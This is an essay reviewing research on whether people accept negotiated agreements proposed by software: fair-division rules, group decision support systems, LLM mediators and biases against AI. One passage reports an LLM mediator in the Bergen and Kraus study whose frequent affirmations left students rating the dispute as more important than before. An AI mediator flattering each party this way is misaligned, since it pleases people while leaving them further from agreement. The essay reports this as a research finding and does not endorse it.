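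In the example, the seller first wins price and payment, which it values at 90 points, and the buyer wins delivery, which it values at 60. Price moves first because the seller values it at only twice what the buyer does, compared with three times for payment. Setting the price one-third of the way from the seller's preferred figure to the buyer's gives each side 70 points.

If both parties are honest, the Adjusted Winner procedure produces an efficient agreement in which they get equal scores and neither prefers the other's share. But it compares one person's points with another's, which Nash's rule avoids. It also needs an issue that can be divided, as a price can but a permanent contract can't. In *Adjusted Winner*, Bredereck, Briman and colleagues point out that having to split items causes practical complications, and propose selling some of them instead.

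The table compares the two rules when the seller is honest and the buyer may not be. All scores use the parties' true weights.

| Buyer reports (price, delivery, payment) | Nash's rule: buyer, seller | Adjusted Winner: buyer, seller |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 60, 10 (honest) | 60, 90 | 70, 70 |
| 30, 50, 20 | 65, 75 | 68, 66 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 75, 60 | 75, 60 |

The small lie that helped the buyer under Nash's rule leaves it two points worse off under Adjusted Winner, but the larger lie helps under both. The buyer knows that the seller hardly cares about delivery, so it can win delivery with 30 points and use the rest to get a better price.

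This trick is risky for a buyer who doesn't know the seller's priorities. If the seller's weights are 50, 40 and 10, an honest buyer would get 60 points under Adjusted Winner. A buyer who reports 60, 30 and 10 would lose delivery and get a package worth about 27 points, which it would have to refuse. A program that keeps both sides' preferences confidential therefore makes lying riskier. This protection is weaker between companies that renew a contract every year, since each can learn the other's priorities from past deals.

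Daniel and Parco, in *Fair, Efficient and Envy-Free Bargaining*, tested Adjusted Winner in the laboratory. Schneider and Krämer (2004), in *The Limitations of Fair Division*, tested two similar procedures, adjusted Knaster and proportional Knaster, against divide-and-choose, in which one person makes two shares and the other picks one. Participants largely preferred adjusted Knaster, so people don't necessarily object to a formula that divides things for them. But this preference isn't evidence that they would give the formula honest numbers.

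*Countering Negotiation Power Asymmetries by Using the Adjusted Winner Algorithm* (2023) modifies Adjusted Winner to improve agreements that people have already negotiated, which is also the aim of Raiffa's procedure.

### Marking an interview

Language models may be better than sliders and points at finding out what the parties want, but we can't tell from the web-domain experiment because Yang and Nyarko had no correct answers to check the interviews against.

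Researchers could test an interview by reusing the case of Fado and Mosico. One group would read a client's preferences and then answer a model's questions, and researchers would compare the model's estimates with the correct scores. Another group would enter their scores by direct rating. On Inspire, 23 to 31 per cent of agents got the order right, so an interview that got it right much more often would be a clear improvement.

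Testing people's own preferences is harder. After the interview, the model could predict which of two packages each person would choose in a series of choices with real consequences. Some choices should appear twice, since people don't always choose the same package both times. If they repeat their choice 85 per cent of the time, a model that predicts 80 per cent of choices correctly is about as accurate as anyone could expect.

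Researchers have also yet to measure whether accurate scores make people more likely to accept proposals. In the Fado and Mosico study, the researchers calculated the proposals afterwards, so no negotiator accepted or refused one. An experiment could show agents packages that rank high on the agents' own mistaken scores but below the existing deal on their client's true scores. If agents refuse these and accept the packages that really are better, many past refusals may have been sound judgements about bad proposals. If they accept whichever package is shown with the higher score, a high acceptance rate may show only that people trust the software's arithmetic.

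## Do groups prefer help with discussion to a proposed answer?

Stating accurate weights is hard. A group that reaches agreement by talking can skip this step, because members can say when they dislike a term. This is one argument for software that organises the discussion and leaves the answer to the group. From the 1980s on, researchers tested many such systems with committees and management teams, and the results bear on whether people mainly want help finding a good answer or would rather reach one themselves.

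### Inside an electronic meeting room

Much of the software ran in specially equipped rooms. *Labor-Management Contract Negotiations in an Electronic Meeting Room* (Carmel, Herniter and Nunamaker, 1993) describes one at the University of Arizona, with networked computers around a U-shaped table and a projector that showed everyone the same screen.

A typical session there began with electronic brainstorming. Each person received a sheet with the same question at the top, typed a comment and swapped the sheet for someone else's, where they could reply or raise something new. The sheets didn't show anyone's name. The group then reduced the comments to a list of issues, and each member ranked the list. The program combined the rankings and displayed the result, and the group discussed it aloud. A human facilitator ran the software and kept the group to its agenda.

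Letting everyone type at once helps more as a group grows. If twenty people share an hour of talk equally, each gets three minutes, but if they type, they can all contribute for the whole hour. Two negotiators lose much less by taking turns, which may be why typing alone did little for pairs in the engine-parts experiments.

*A Foundation for the Study of Group Decision Support Systems* (DeSanctis and Gallupe, 1987) distinguishes three levels of support by how far the software intervenes in the decision. Suppose a committee has to choose a site for a clinic. Level 1 software makes communication easier, for example by letting members list the drawbacks of each site anonymously. Level 2 software adds methods for deciding. Members might agree on weights for cost and access, score each site and let the program calculate the totals. Level 3 software controls the pattern of communication, perhaps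 by requiring everyone to comment on a site before anyone can vote.

Even at Level 2, the committee applies the method itself and can see where the totals come from, whereas a neutral program would learn in private what each member wants and return with a finished package. The research on these systems therefore mostly compares help with talking to help with deciding, and offers less evidence on how groups respond to an answer from outside.

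### Help with deciding

*The Impact of Technological Support on Groups* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1989) reviewed the early studies and separated tools that structured the decision from tools that mainly carried communication. The table gives the overall pattern it found.

| | Tools that structured the decision | Tools that mainly carried communication |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | rose | rose |
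| Domination by a few members | fell | fell |
| Depth of analysis | rose | rose |
| Decision quality | rose | rose |
| Time needed | mixed results | rose |
| Consensus | rose | fell |

Decision tools and communication tools differed most clearly in their effect on consensus. Pinsonneault and Kraemer suggest that decision tools kept people focused on the task, so wider participation still led towards agreement. With communication tools, some of the extra participation seems to have gone into political manoeuvring. Decision tools also tended to leave people more satisfied with both the decision and the process.

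This is limited evidence against the idea that groups want only help with discussion. Only three studies measured the effect of decision tools on consensus. Two found an increase and one found no effect. Steeb and Johnson, who found an increase, gave some groups a computer program for building decision trees and others only pencil and paper. Pinsonneault and Kraemer point out that following structured steps may have helped more than using a computer. If so, a printed worksheet with the same steps might have worked as well.

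A later review that drew on many more experiments, *Investigating the Moderators of the Group Support Systems Use with Meta-Analysis* (Dennis and Wixom, 2001), found that groups made better decisions with Level 2 tools than with Level 1 tools, but produced no more ideas. This is consistent with the idea that Level 2 tools help people choose among options they can already list. Facilitators improved both the decisions and people's satisfaction with the process. People were also more satisfied with the process when they were generating ideas than when they were making a decision.

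But groups still made better decisions when they talked as well as typed, according to *A Meta-Analysis of Effectiveness, Efficiency, and Participant Satisfaction in Group Support Systems* (Dennis, Haley and Vandenberg, 1996). Typing alone worked well for generating ideas. Overall, software improved decisions and increased the number of ideas, but it made groups take longer and had no effect on satisfaction. Large groups benefited much more than small ones.

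The benefits were unreliable. *An assessment of group support systems experimental research* (Fjermestad and Hiltz, 1998) covers about 200 experiments and 1,582 hypotheses. When experimenters compared software with face-to-face meetings, the most common result was no difference, and only 16.6 per cent of the effects favoured the software. In experiments on generating ideas with seven to ten groups per condition, the figure was 29 per cent. *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research* (2004) covers 145 experiments and gives a similar figure, 29.2 per cent.

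These percentages make the software look worse than it probably was. If it improved results by half a standard deviation, which is a useful amount, an experiment with eight groups in each condition would find a significant difference only about 15 per cent of the time. Many results of "no difference" may therefore come from experiments that were too small to detect one.

Studies outside the laboratory give the opposite impression. *Case and field studies of group support systems* (Fjermestad and Hiltz, 2000) reviewed 38 of them and reported improvements in 91.5 per cent of cases. Some of the difference from laboratory results may be real, since organisations often bring larger groups, and the laboratory results suggest that these benefit more. But the figure is probably also inflated, because case studies often have no comparison group and, as Pinsonneault and Kraemer warn, managers who travel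 to a university to try its software are likely to be unusually keen on it.

### The clinic's labour contract

Carmel and colleagues give the fullest account of a real negotiation that used such software. In the spring of 1990, a union and the managers of a non-profit clinic used the Arizona room to negotiate their annual contract, which covered 120 employees. The 13 sessions took 57 hours, of which the two sides spent 7 preparing separately, 15 discussing the issues together and 35 bargaining. They shook hands at 2:40 a.m., nearly three hours after the old contract had expired. Both sides ratified the new contract, the union's members unanimously.

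The software clearly helped with drafting. In earlier years, one side, usually management, wrote new wording overnight, and the two sides argued about it again at the next meeting. In the Arizona room, a mediator typed the wording onto the shared screen as the two sides discussed it, and they could approve it immediately. Their leaders thought this saved time overall.

During the bargaining sessions, however, the negotiators mostly talked. Carmel and colleagues recorded what each negotiator was doing every ten minutes and found them using the software 23 per cent of the time, mainly to look at documents. In the final minutes, as they exchanged offers rapidly, they stopped dictating their proposals to the mediator.

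The structured discussion before bargaining also changed less than its designers had hoped. The two sides described each other's roles and problems in a four-hour exercise that nobody referred to again. A joint brainstorming session on medical costs and fair pay produced 169 comments but had no visible effect on the formal proposals. The union presented the demands it had typed up weeks earlier, although management kept revising its own until bargaining began. Both sides were impatient to start. The union's field representative at first dismissed the early sessions as "a lot of double talk and bull", but later called them critical for understanding the other side and beginning to trust it.

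We can't tell how much of the success was due to the software, because four changes were made at once: the computers, a new negotiating method, two mediators and a neutral, comfortable room. Each depended on the others. For example, the mediators ran the software, which made it easier for them to enforce the method. There was also no comparison with a similar negotiation that had only some of these changes. The negotiators rated their satisfaction with the mediators at 4.7 out of 5, the meeting room at 4.2 and the software at 3.8, but people can be wrong about what helped them. The mediators were also two of the three researchers who wrote the study, so they were partly judging their own work.

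The contract might also have been signed without any of this help. The two sides negotiated every year, and nobody had threatened a strike.

Carmel and colleagues report that the negotiators never asked the computer to suggest a compromise. The software had no such feature, so this is weak evidence that they wanted to find the answer themselves. They did accept at least one compromise that a human mediator suggested, so they were evidently willing to take an answer from outside, at least from a person who had spent weeks in the room with them.

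A program that calculated a compromise would also have needed information that the two sides guarded. When the mediators opened a spreadsheet on the shared screen to compare salary scenarios, a union member took the lead. The mediators had expected management to dominate because it had more experience with such tools, but management held back because it did not want to reveal its finances. A neutral program that received the figures in confidence might have had more success.

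### Dividing by formula or by discussion

*Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) compared algorithms with discussion as ways for groups to divide things among their members. Mathematicians have proved the algorithms fair under certain definitions. In the first study, 30 per cent of participants thought the algorithm's division was less than fair to themselves, and 36 per cent thought it less than fair to the group. In the second, participants considered divisions reached by discussion fairer than the algorithm's, although the difference depended on people's power within the group and how much they knew about programming.

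The participants gave two reasons that are familiar from negotiation. Turning preferences into numbers was prone to error, and the algorithm assumed that people wanted as much as possible for themselves, while some also cared about what others received. Suppose three flatmates are dividing the rooms in a new flat, and one of them values the largest room most but would gladly give it to a friend who works from home. An algorithm that uses only the points for each room gives that person the largest room. In a conversation, that person could offer it to the friend.

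These results fit the reasonable-refusal view, with two reservations. Most participants in the first study considered the algorithm's division fair. Rating fairness is also different from deciding whether to accept, since people may call a division slightly unfair and still take it to avoid an hour of argument.

Whether people prefer a formula also depends on the alternative. The participants in Schneider and Krämer's experiment who preferred a formula were comparing it with divide-and-choose, which involves no conversation and so gives people little chance to explain what they need or to be generous. They might not have preferred the formula to a good discussion.

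### Statements that a language model drafts

Software can now both support discussion and propose an answer, because a language model can turn what people write into a draft for the whole group to approve. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question, and the model used these to draft group statements. The members ranked the drafts and criticised the most popular one, which the model then revised. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

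The 56 per cent preference for the machine's draft is modest, but any preference for it is notable. However, the participants supplied the opinions, ranked the drafts and wrote the criticisms, so the result is poor evidence that groups would welcome an answer they had no part in.

The British groups also had little at stake. Michiel Bakker, who helped develop the Habermas Machine, later worked on a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during a war. *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which ran from April to July 2024 with members of organisations in the Alliance for Middle East Peace. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues to build trust in the process. About 138 people then took part in a joint dialogue.

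In the joint dialogue, participants answered questions anonymously in Hebrew, Arabic or English and voted on some of each other's answers. A program predicted the votes they had not cast. It then looked for answers that appealed to all three groups, partly by giving each answer a simple score:

score of an answer = the lowest share of agreement in any group

If 95 per cent of one group agrees with an answer, 90 per cent of another and 60 per cent of the third, its score is 60 per cent. A large group therefore can't outvote a small one. A language model condensed the high-scoring answers into short statements, keeping the participants' own words where it could. Reviewers from all sides checked the statements, and the participants took a final vote that involved no AI.

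Konya and colleagues published ten of the resulting statements, five addressed to world leaders and five to people in the region. On the same measure, support for them ranged from 84 to 96 per cent. The participants' top demand of world leaders, an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, had 92 per cent support. A call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements also had 92 per cent, so not every statement was bland.

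The figures are less reliable than they look. Only 71 people voted on all ten statements: 50 Israeli Jews, 14 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 7 Palestinian citizens of Israel. One vote in the group of 14 changes its figure by seven percentage points. The participants were all peacebuilders, who probably agreed on more than other Israelis and Palestinians did. The process also selected statements for their expected support before the vote, and the researchers published only those intended for an outside audience. Konya and colleagues compare the result with citizens' assemblies, whose recommendations generally get 60 to 95 per cent support, but the members of those assemblies are not usually all committed to the same cause.

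This was still a real achievement, since few people at the time expected a constructive joint dialogue, and it came partly from ordinary conversation. The Israeli Jewish group had said that justifying the attack of October 7th would cross a red line. In a small meeting of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators, some worried that this would forbid any explanation of why the attack happened. They worked out that claiming the attack was morally right would cross the line, while describing its causes would not. They reached this distinction by talking to each other, without a vote or a model's summary, and it made the joint dialogue easier.

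### Endorsing a statement and accepting terms

Agreeing with a statement is much easier than accepting a contract. One of the ten statements calls for an international fund to lay the foundations of a lasting solution, and at least 93 per cent of every group agreed. The statement does not specify how much money the fund needs, who would pay or who would control it, and the people who voted for it did not have to contribute. Each of these questions could have divided them if they had been negotiating the fund's charter.

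Konya and colleagues warn that a method based only on agreement tends to favour vague statements, because people agree on them more readily than on specific ones. They suggest that future systems should also measure how concrete a statement is.

Even if the statements were concrete, a search for points that everyone supports would miss trades. In the earlier example, package A benefits both the buyer and the seller because each gets its way on the issue it values most. If a program asked them to vote on each term separately, the buyer would reject the price and the payment terms, and the seller would reject the delivery date. Each term would score zero, so the program would discard the whole package.

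A negotiator accepts some unwelcome terms to get others, so a program that looks for deals has to ask about complete packages. Konya and colleagues similarly propose letting a model combine ideas that would not win support on their own. That would make the process more like a negotiation and would probably make high support harder to reach.

A refusal also matters more for a contract than for a group statement. A statement with 84 per cent support can still go into a letter, and those who disagree lose little, but a contract between two companies fails if either refuses. Adding parties makes failure more likely. If ten parties each had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a deal and decided independently, all ten would accept it only 35 per cent of the time.

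For these reasons, the peacebuilders' votes are weak evidence of how often people would accept binding terms from a machine. They are better evidence that a model can help hostile groups prepare for a negotiation by showing them where they already agree.

### Does taking part make people more likely to accept?

Designers often hope that people will more readily accept an answer they helped produce. This is plausible, and some participants' comments support it. One peacebuilder called the process "very validating" and said it gave them hope, and an Alliance leader said the organisation would use it again. The clinic's union representative came to value the long preliminary discussions.

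But the early group studies give reason to doubt that participation alone brings people to an agreement. Both kinds of software increased participation, yet consensus rose with one kind and fell with the other. How people used their extra chance to speak seems to have mattered more.

Taking part can also improve the answer itself, so the psychological effect of taking part is hard to isolate. The interviews in the web-domain experiment, for example, may have raised acceptance because people felt heard or because the model could then write better terms. The Habermas Machine and the peacebuilder process also combine the two effects. None of these studies made the comparison needed to separate them, which is to show the same text to people who had contributed to it and to people with similar views who had not.

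I suspect that taking part raises acceptance, mostly by improving the information in the proposal and exposing bad terms early. If so, a short private interview might achieve most of what a long discussion does, at least when people mainly care about the terms. It would achieve less when they also need to hear each other, as the facilitators did when they discussed October 7th.

Participation is also hard to arrange. The clinic's union had trouble bringing its eleven negotiators together. It held its strategy session on a Saturday because it did not expect the clinic to give them time off, and only half of them came. Most of the employees covered by the contract never sat in the electronic meeting room, but the union's members still ratified the contract unanimously.

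## What people distrust: the machine, the opponent or the procedure

The clinic's union members could ratify their contract without having an opinion of the software, because people they knew had negotiated it. Someone who receives an agreement proposed by a machine has more to worry about. Suppose a program recommends package B to the buyer in the earlier example. The buyer might distrust the machine, thinking that it has misunderstood the launch date. The buyer might also distrust the opponent, suspecting that anything the seller would sign must be a bad deal. Or the buyer might distrust the procedure, suspecting that the seller's company pays for the program and can read what the buyer typed into it. Any of these doubts could lead the buyer to refuse, but they have different remedies.

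### The machine

An electronic mediator can help people reach agreement even if they give it little credit. Druckman, Druckman and Arai tested such a mediator in three experiments, reported in *e-Mediation* (2004). Participants played delegates from two invented countries, Anice and Izeria, in a seven-issue dispute that resembled the one before the 2003 war in Iraq. The case was complex enough to produce an impasse after one round of talks.

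The program then asked the negotiators about the issues, the process and their own delegation. It used their answers to estimate how flexible each side was and showed the likely outcome on a grid that ranged from no agreement to a fair compromise. Finally, it gave advice that addressed the source of the trouble, such as splitting a complex issue into parts, but it did not propose terms.

In the first experiment, the comparison group spent a similar period reflecting instead of using the program. Negotiators who used the program reached significantly more agreements. The effect size was a correlation of 0.32, which would mean success rates of 66 per cent with the program and 34 per cent without it if half of all talks had succeeded. Those who used the program also had a better opinion of the outcome. But they did not find it more helpful than the other group found reflecting, and people judged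 reflection more favourably overall.

In the second experiment, the comparison group received the advice on paper. The program again produced more agreements on most issues, but the people who received the paper advice had a higher opinion of both the outcome and the process.

The third experiment added a live mediator who followed a script. Negotiators who used the program on separate computers reached as many agreements as those with the live mediator, but rated their mediator less helpful. They had some reason to, because fewer of their agreements were integrative, and this difference was large (a correlation of 0.48).

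So people's opinions of the program were a poor guide to whether it helped them agree. Negotiators can't see how their talks would have gone without help, and they may remember a long questionnaire better than its effect.

These results don't show whether people disliked the program because it was a machine or because it was an inferior mediator. Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues (2019) come closer to separating the two reasons in *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation*, because they did not tell participants which kind of mediator they had. Forty-eight pairs of one Jewish and one Arab student at the University of Haifa created illustrated stories about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The members of each pair sat in separate rooms and chose from 157 ready-made phrases, which the software showed to each person in their own language.

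Half the pairs had trained human mediators, and the other half had a program that tracked how confrontational the story was and sent prepared questions. The program first encouraged both students to express their points of view and later steered them towards a shared ending. Anger towards the other group fell by a similar amount with both kinds of mediator.

Students trusted the human mediators more, at 5.15 on a six-point scale compared with 4.44 for the program. But they thought both were almost equally fair. When asked whether the mediator was likely to favour the other participant, they gave average answers of 1.46 for the humans and 1.40 for the program, where 1 meant "not at all". (The test for equivalence allowed a difference of up to 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have overlooked a modest one.)

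Many students probably trusted the program less because they noticed that its prepared questions did not quite fit what they were doing. That would be a fault in the mediator's work, and a better program could correct it. Prejudice against machines is a less likely explanation, because 36 of the 48 students who had the program thought it was a person. If those 36 had trusted it as much as the other group trusted the human mediators, the remaining 12 would have had to give it an average rating of only 2.3 to produce the whole gap.

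A language model can respond to what a person has just written, which should help it earn trust. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked for about ten minutes to a system built on GPT-4o, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI system and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human.

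The almost identical gains don't establish that people trust the two equally. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations. The students also never went on to negotiate, so nobody knows whether their trust would have survived a proposal they disliked.

The AI system predicted the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error 36 per cent smaller. But about 37 per cent of its messages contained some affirmation, compared with 19 per cent of the human mediators', and students often called it "too positive". After talking to it, students rated the issues in the dispute as slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important, by 0.36 points.

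This is a reason not to treat trust as the goal. A mediator that privately tells each roommate that their wishes are reasonable may be popular with all three and still leave them further from agreement. In a second study, Bergen and Kraus rewrote the system's instructions so that it would challenge vague answers and ask how a roommate might see things. The share of messages that contained affirmation fell to about 17 per cent.

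Knowing that advice comes from a machine can also lower people's opinion of it. In an experiment in *Me vs. the machine?*, everyone read the same advice written by ChatGPT, but some were told that another online worker had written it. Those who knew it came from ChatGPT rated it less effective, less authentic and lower in quality, and were less inclined to recommend following it.

However, a lower opinion of the source doesn't always make its words less effective. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested AI-written political messages, which moved readers' support for a policy by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labeled as human-written moved support about one point more than those labeled as AI-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, so they had not overlooked it.

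Neither experiment asked people to accept terms that would have real consequences for them. The jersey dispute in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* came closer to a real negotiation, but the researchers told the sellers only afterwards that AI had played the other roles. The mediator's calming effect therefore doesn't show how angry people respond to a mediator they know is a machine.

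### The opponent

People tend to think less of a proposal when the other side has made it, an effect called reactive devaluation. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes Cold War research in which Ross, Constance Stillinger and others asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Of those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 44 per cent of those told that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

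A third group was told that the plan came from unnamed policy analysts, and 80 per cent of them thought it at least even-handed. Attributing the plan to analysts rather than the opponent therefore recovered 36 of the 46 percentage points lost, with no machine involved.

*Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports the same tendency in a conflict where people had much more at stake. Israeli Jews judged a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel both thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed the other side had written it.

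Jewish participants with hawkish views thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, whereas Jewish doves did not. The hawks' distrust seems to have depended on what they thought the proposer wanted, not only on the proposer's nationality. A company's negotiators might similarly distrust software chosen by their own head office if they think head office wants a quick deal on any terms.

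Some devaluation is reasonable. A seller who proposes package A presumably likes it, which is useful information for the buyer. But it doesn't follow that the buyer must lose. Package A gives the seller 90 points and the buyer 60, ten more than the buyer would get from the midpoints.

The source can also change what the terms mean. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined how interpretations of the terms contribute to devaluation. If a contract promises delivery "within a reasonable time", a buyer may expect a week from a trusted supplier and a month from a distrusted one. The buyer may well be right, since the supplier will decide what counts as reasonable. Having a neutral party draft the terms doesn't remove this problem, because the distrusted supplier still has to carry them out.

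A machine could still be a convenient neutral author, and people seem to think AI has less of an agenda. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) describes four experiments with a reported total of 2,116 people, although the four samples add up to 2,100. Each participant read a message that argued against their own view. Everyone in an experiment read the same text, but some believed that AI had written it and others that it came from people.

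| Topic | AI source | Human source | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare | ChatGPT | another participant | AI seemed less biased (4.14 against 4.64) |
| Universal healthcare | ChatGPT | an expert | AI seemed less biased (4.21 against 5.06) |
| Vaccination | Bard | a social media influencer | people were more receptive to AI |
| Gun control | PaLM 2 | an advocacy group | people were more receptive to AI and felt warmer towards the other side |

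People also thought AI was better informed and less intent on persuading them. In Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Tormala explains that people tend to dismiss what a person on the other side says because they assume that person is uninformed, biased and just trying to win, an assumption they don't make about a machine.

The human sources in Lu and colleagues' study make AI look especially good, since influencers and advocacy groups are usually trying to persuade people. The comparison with an expert is more informative, but an expert arguing for a policy is not a neutral mediator either. Among the pedestrians in the Cold War study, unnamed human analysts did almost as well as the president. Lu and colleagues' results therefore don't show that a machine would do better than a trusted neutral person.

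Being open to an argument is also much easier than accepting a contract, because it doesn't commit the reader to anything. Tormala cautions that the studies did not address whether the information was accurate. In a negotiation, a reader who is less guarded because the author is a machine may accept a bad term as well as a good one.

### When the opponent is a machine

The advantage of being a machine seems to disappear when the machine is competing with people for the same money. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, the players had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. One round, chosen at random, determined the bonus.

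The screen identified each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision. Players did not know their own label, so those shown as AI had no reason to bargain differently. The experiment therefore measures how people treat an opponent they believe to be AI, separately from how AI bargains.

In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled as human. Players labelled as AI were part of the final deal in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for those labelled as human, but 71 per cent of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join. The bias was visible in the opening offers, where players labelled as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI.

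Even when all three players accepted the deal, players shown as human still earned about £0.12 more. Unanimous acceptance therefore doesn't mean that people divided the gain evenly, or that everyone would accept the same division if they knew how others were treating them.

People were less generous to AI players even when a person would receive the money. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players were independent and others that they were acting for a human. The penalty was £0.160 per round for independent AI and £0.148 for AI acting for a human, a difference that could easily be chance. The data don't rule out a small benefit from mentioning the human, but it was clearly too small to remove the penalty.

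These findings need not contradict those of Lu and colleagues. A mediator that proposes terms for a buyer and a seller takes no share of the points, so treating it badly saves nobody any money. An AI opponent takes a share, so each point withheld from it can go to someone else.

The belief that an AI system has no pride, anger or personal stake could also help it as a mediator and hurt it as an opponent. As a mediator, it seems to have no reason to mislead people. As an opponent, it seems unlikely to resent a low offer or suffer from one, so people may offer it less. This is my interpretation, and Godazgar and colleagues leave open whether players expected AI to bargain differently or felt less obliged to be fair to it.

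When a deal-finding agent works for one side, the other party may distrust its proposals because they come from the opponent, and may offer it less because it is a machine. This gives the agent's user a reason to hide its involvement. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that people show less trust, fairness and cooperation when they know AI is deciding for someone, but behave normally when they are unsure. If many users hid their agents, everyone would have reason to wonder whether they were dealing with a person or a machine.

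None of these experiments tested the most important comparison here, which is how people respond to the same package when told it comes from the opponent, the opponent's AI agent, a neutral person or a neutral AI system. If acceptance depended mainly on whether the source was neutral, negotiators would gain little beyond lower costs by replacing a trusted human mediator with a machine.

### The procedure

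The way people use a program can matter as much as the program itself. In the third experiment in *e-Mediation*, pairs who used the electronic mediator together at one computer reached significantly more agreements than pairs who used it separately, and more than pairs with the live mediator. More of their agreements were also integrative than those of the pairs who used it separately.

One possible reason is that neither negotiator had to wonder what the other was telling the program. But sitting together also gave them more time to talk, and that alone might have produced the extra agreements. Although these pairs reached more agreements, they still considered the program less helpful than others considered the live mediator.

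People also care about having a say. Zancanaro and colleagues examined what predicted the students' satisfaction with their finished story. Satisfaction was 0.48 points higher for each extra point in the students' rating of the interaction with their partner, 0.21 points higher for each extra point in their rating of being able to express themselves, and 0.16 points higher for each extra point of trust in the mediator. Together these ratings accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in satisfaction.

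This suggests that trusting the mediator matters, but less than a good exchange with the other person. It is only a correlation, and students in a good mood may have rated everything highly. Still, it fits other results. The negotiators who valued a period of reflection over a more effective program had kept control of their own thinking. In the web-domain experiment, people were more satisfied after an interview about their needs, and they could still refuse whatever the model wrote.

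People seem more willing to confide in a neutral party than in their opponent. In a laboratory conflict game, Casella and Friedman found that people's messages were significantly more sincere when sent to a mediator instead of the opponent. Yet peaceful outcomes were no more frequent, even when the mediator was a computer running the program that should, in theory, have produced the most peace. The best outcome depended on almost complete honesty. People told only small lies and lost little by them, but those lies were enough to cause significantly more conflict.

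Confidentiality therefore helps people be honest, but it may not make them honest enough. A neutral mediator that never repeats what it was told can still reveal information through its proposal. Suppose a program interviews the buyer and seller of a web domain, then proposes that the seller transfer it this week for an extra $500. The seller can infer that the buyer is in a hurry. If the buyer refuses because $500 seems too much, the original deal stands, but the seller now knows that the buyer is in a hurry.

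A program could reduce this risk by asking the buyer for permission before proposing a faster transfer, though this gives the buyer another decision to make. It could also include several changes in each proposal so that the seller can't tell which one mattered to the buyer, but this may add terms that nobody wants.

People may also worry that information will leave the negotiation. If the clinic's managers had given a program their financial figures in confidence, they would have had to trust whoever stored them. The figures would also be valuable in a later dispute between the clinic and one of its suppliers, if the same provider handled it.

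### Whom the system serves

Zancanaro and colleagues built an automated mediator partly because a human mediator's ethnicity can make one side suspect bias. A program has no ethnicity, but it can still seem biased because of which company made it, who is paying for it, or who chose it for the negotiation.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested how easily this happens. In the United States, 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version also discussed the possible political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with a politician from that party.

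Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the effect by 28 per cent (margin of error 16 to 40 per cent). A milder warning without the material about Altman reduced it by 23 per cent. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. They also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less and were less willing to repeat the exercise.

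The model and its instructions were the same for everyone, so its behaviour before the warning can't explain the difference. In a negotiation, a party that expects a mediator's proposal to be unfavourable would have an obvious motive to issue such a warning, and could tell everyone beforehand who funds the mediator.

Suspicion about whose interests the system serves can be reasonable, because bias is very hard to detect in a single proposal. In the earlier example, a program that secretly favoured the seller could recommend package A every time. A buyer who saw only A could not tell whether the program was biased or was simply applying Nash's rule. Accepting A would leave the buyer 10 points better off in either case, but the buyer might still refuse, to avoid encouraging a system that always gives the seller the larger gain.

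If the reasonable-refusal view is right, people should refuse the same package more often when the other side chose the software than when both sides did. Experimenters could test this cheaply, but in the studies described so far the researchers usually supplied the system themselves, so participants had little reason to think it worked for their opponent.

### What a better model would change

Better models should reduce distrust that comes from bad mediation. A model can ask fewer and more relevant questions than the program in *e-Mediation*, and it can respond to what people say, which the Haifa mediator could not do. Bergen and Kraus more than halved their system's flattery by changing its instructions, without using a stronger model. A system that understands what people want should also make fewer proposals that strike them as foolish.

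Better models could also partly reduce distrust of an opponent. A model can replace "a reasonable time" with a date, name the person responsible and set a penalty for delay, so that less depends on the supplier's goodwill. It can also explain to the buyer why the supplier likes package A and what the buyer gains from it. But a dishonest supplier may still break a precise contract, and no improvement in the model can prevent that.

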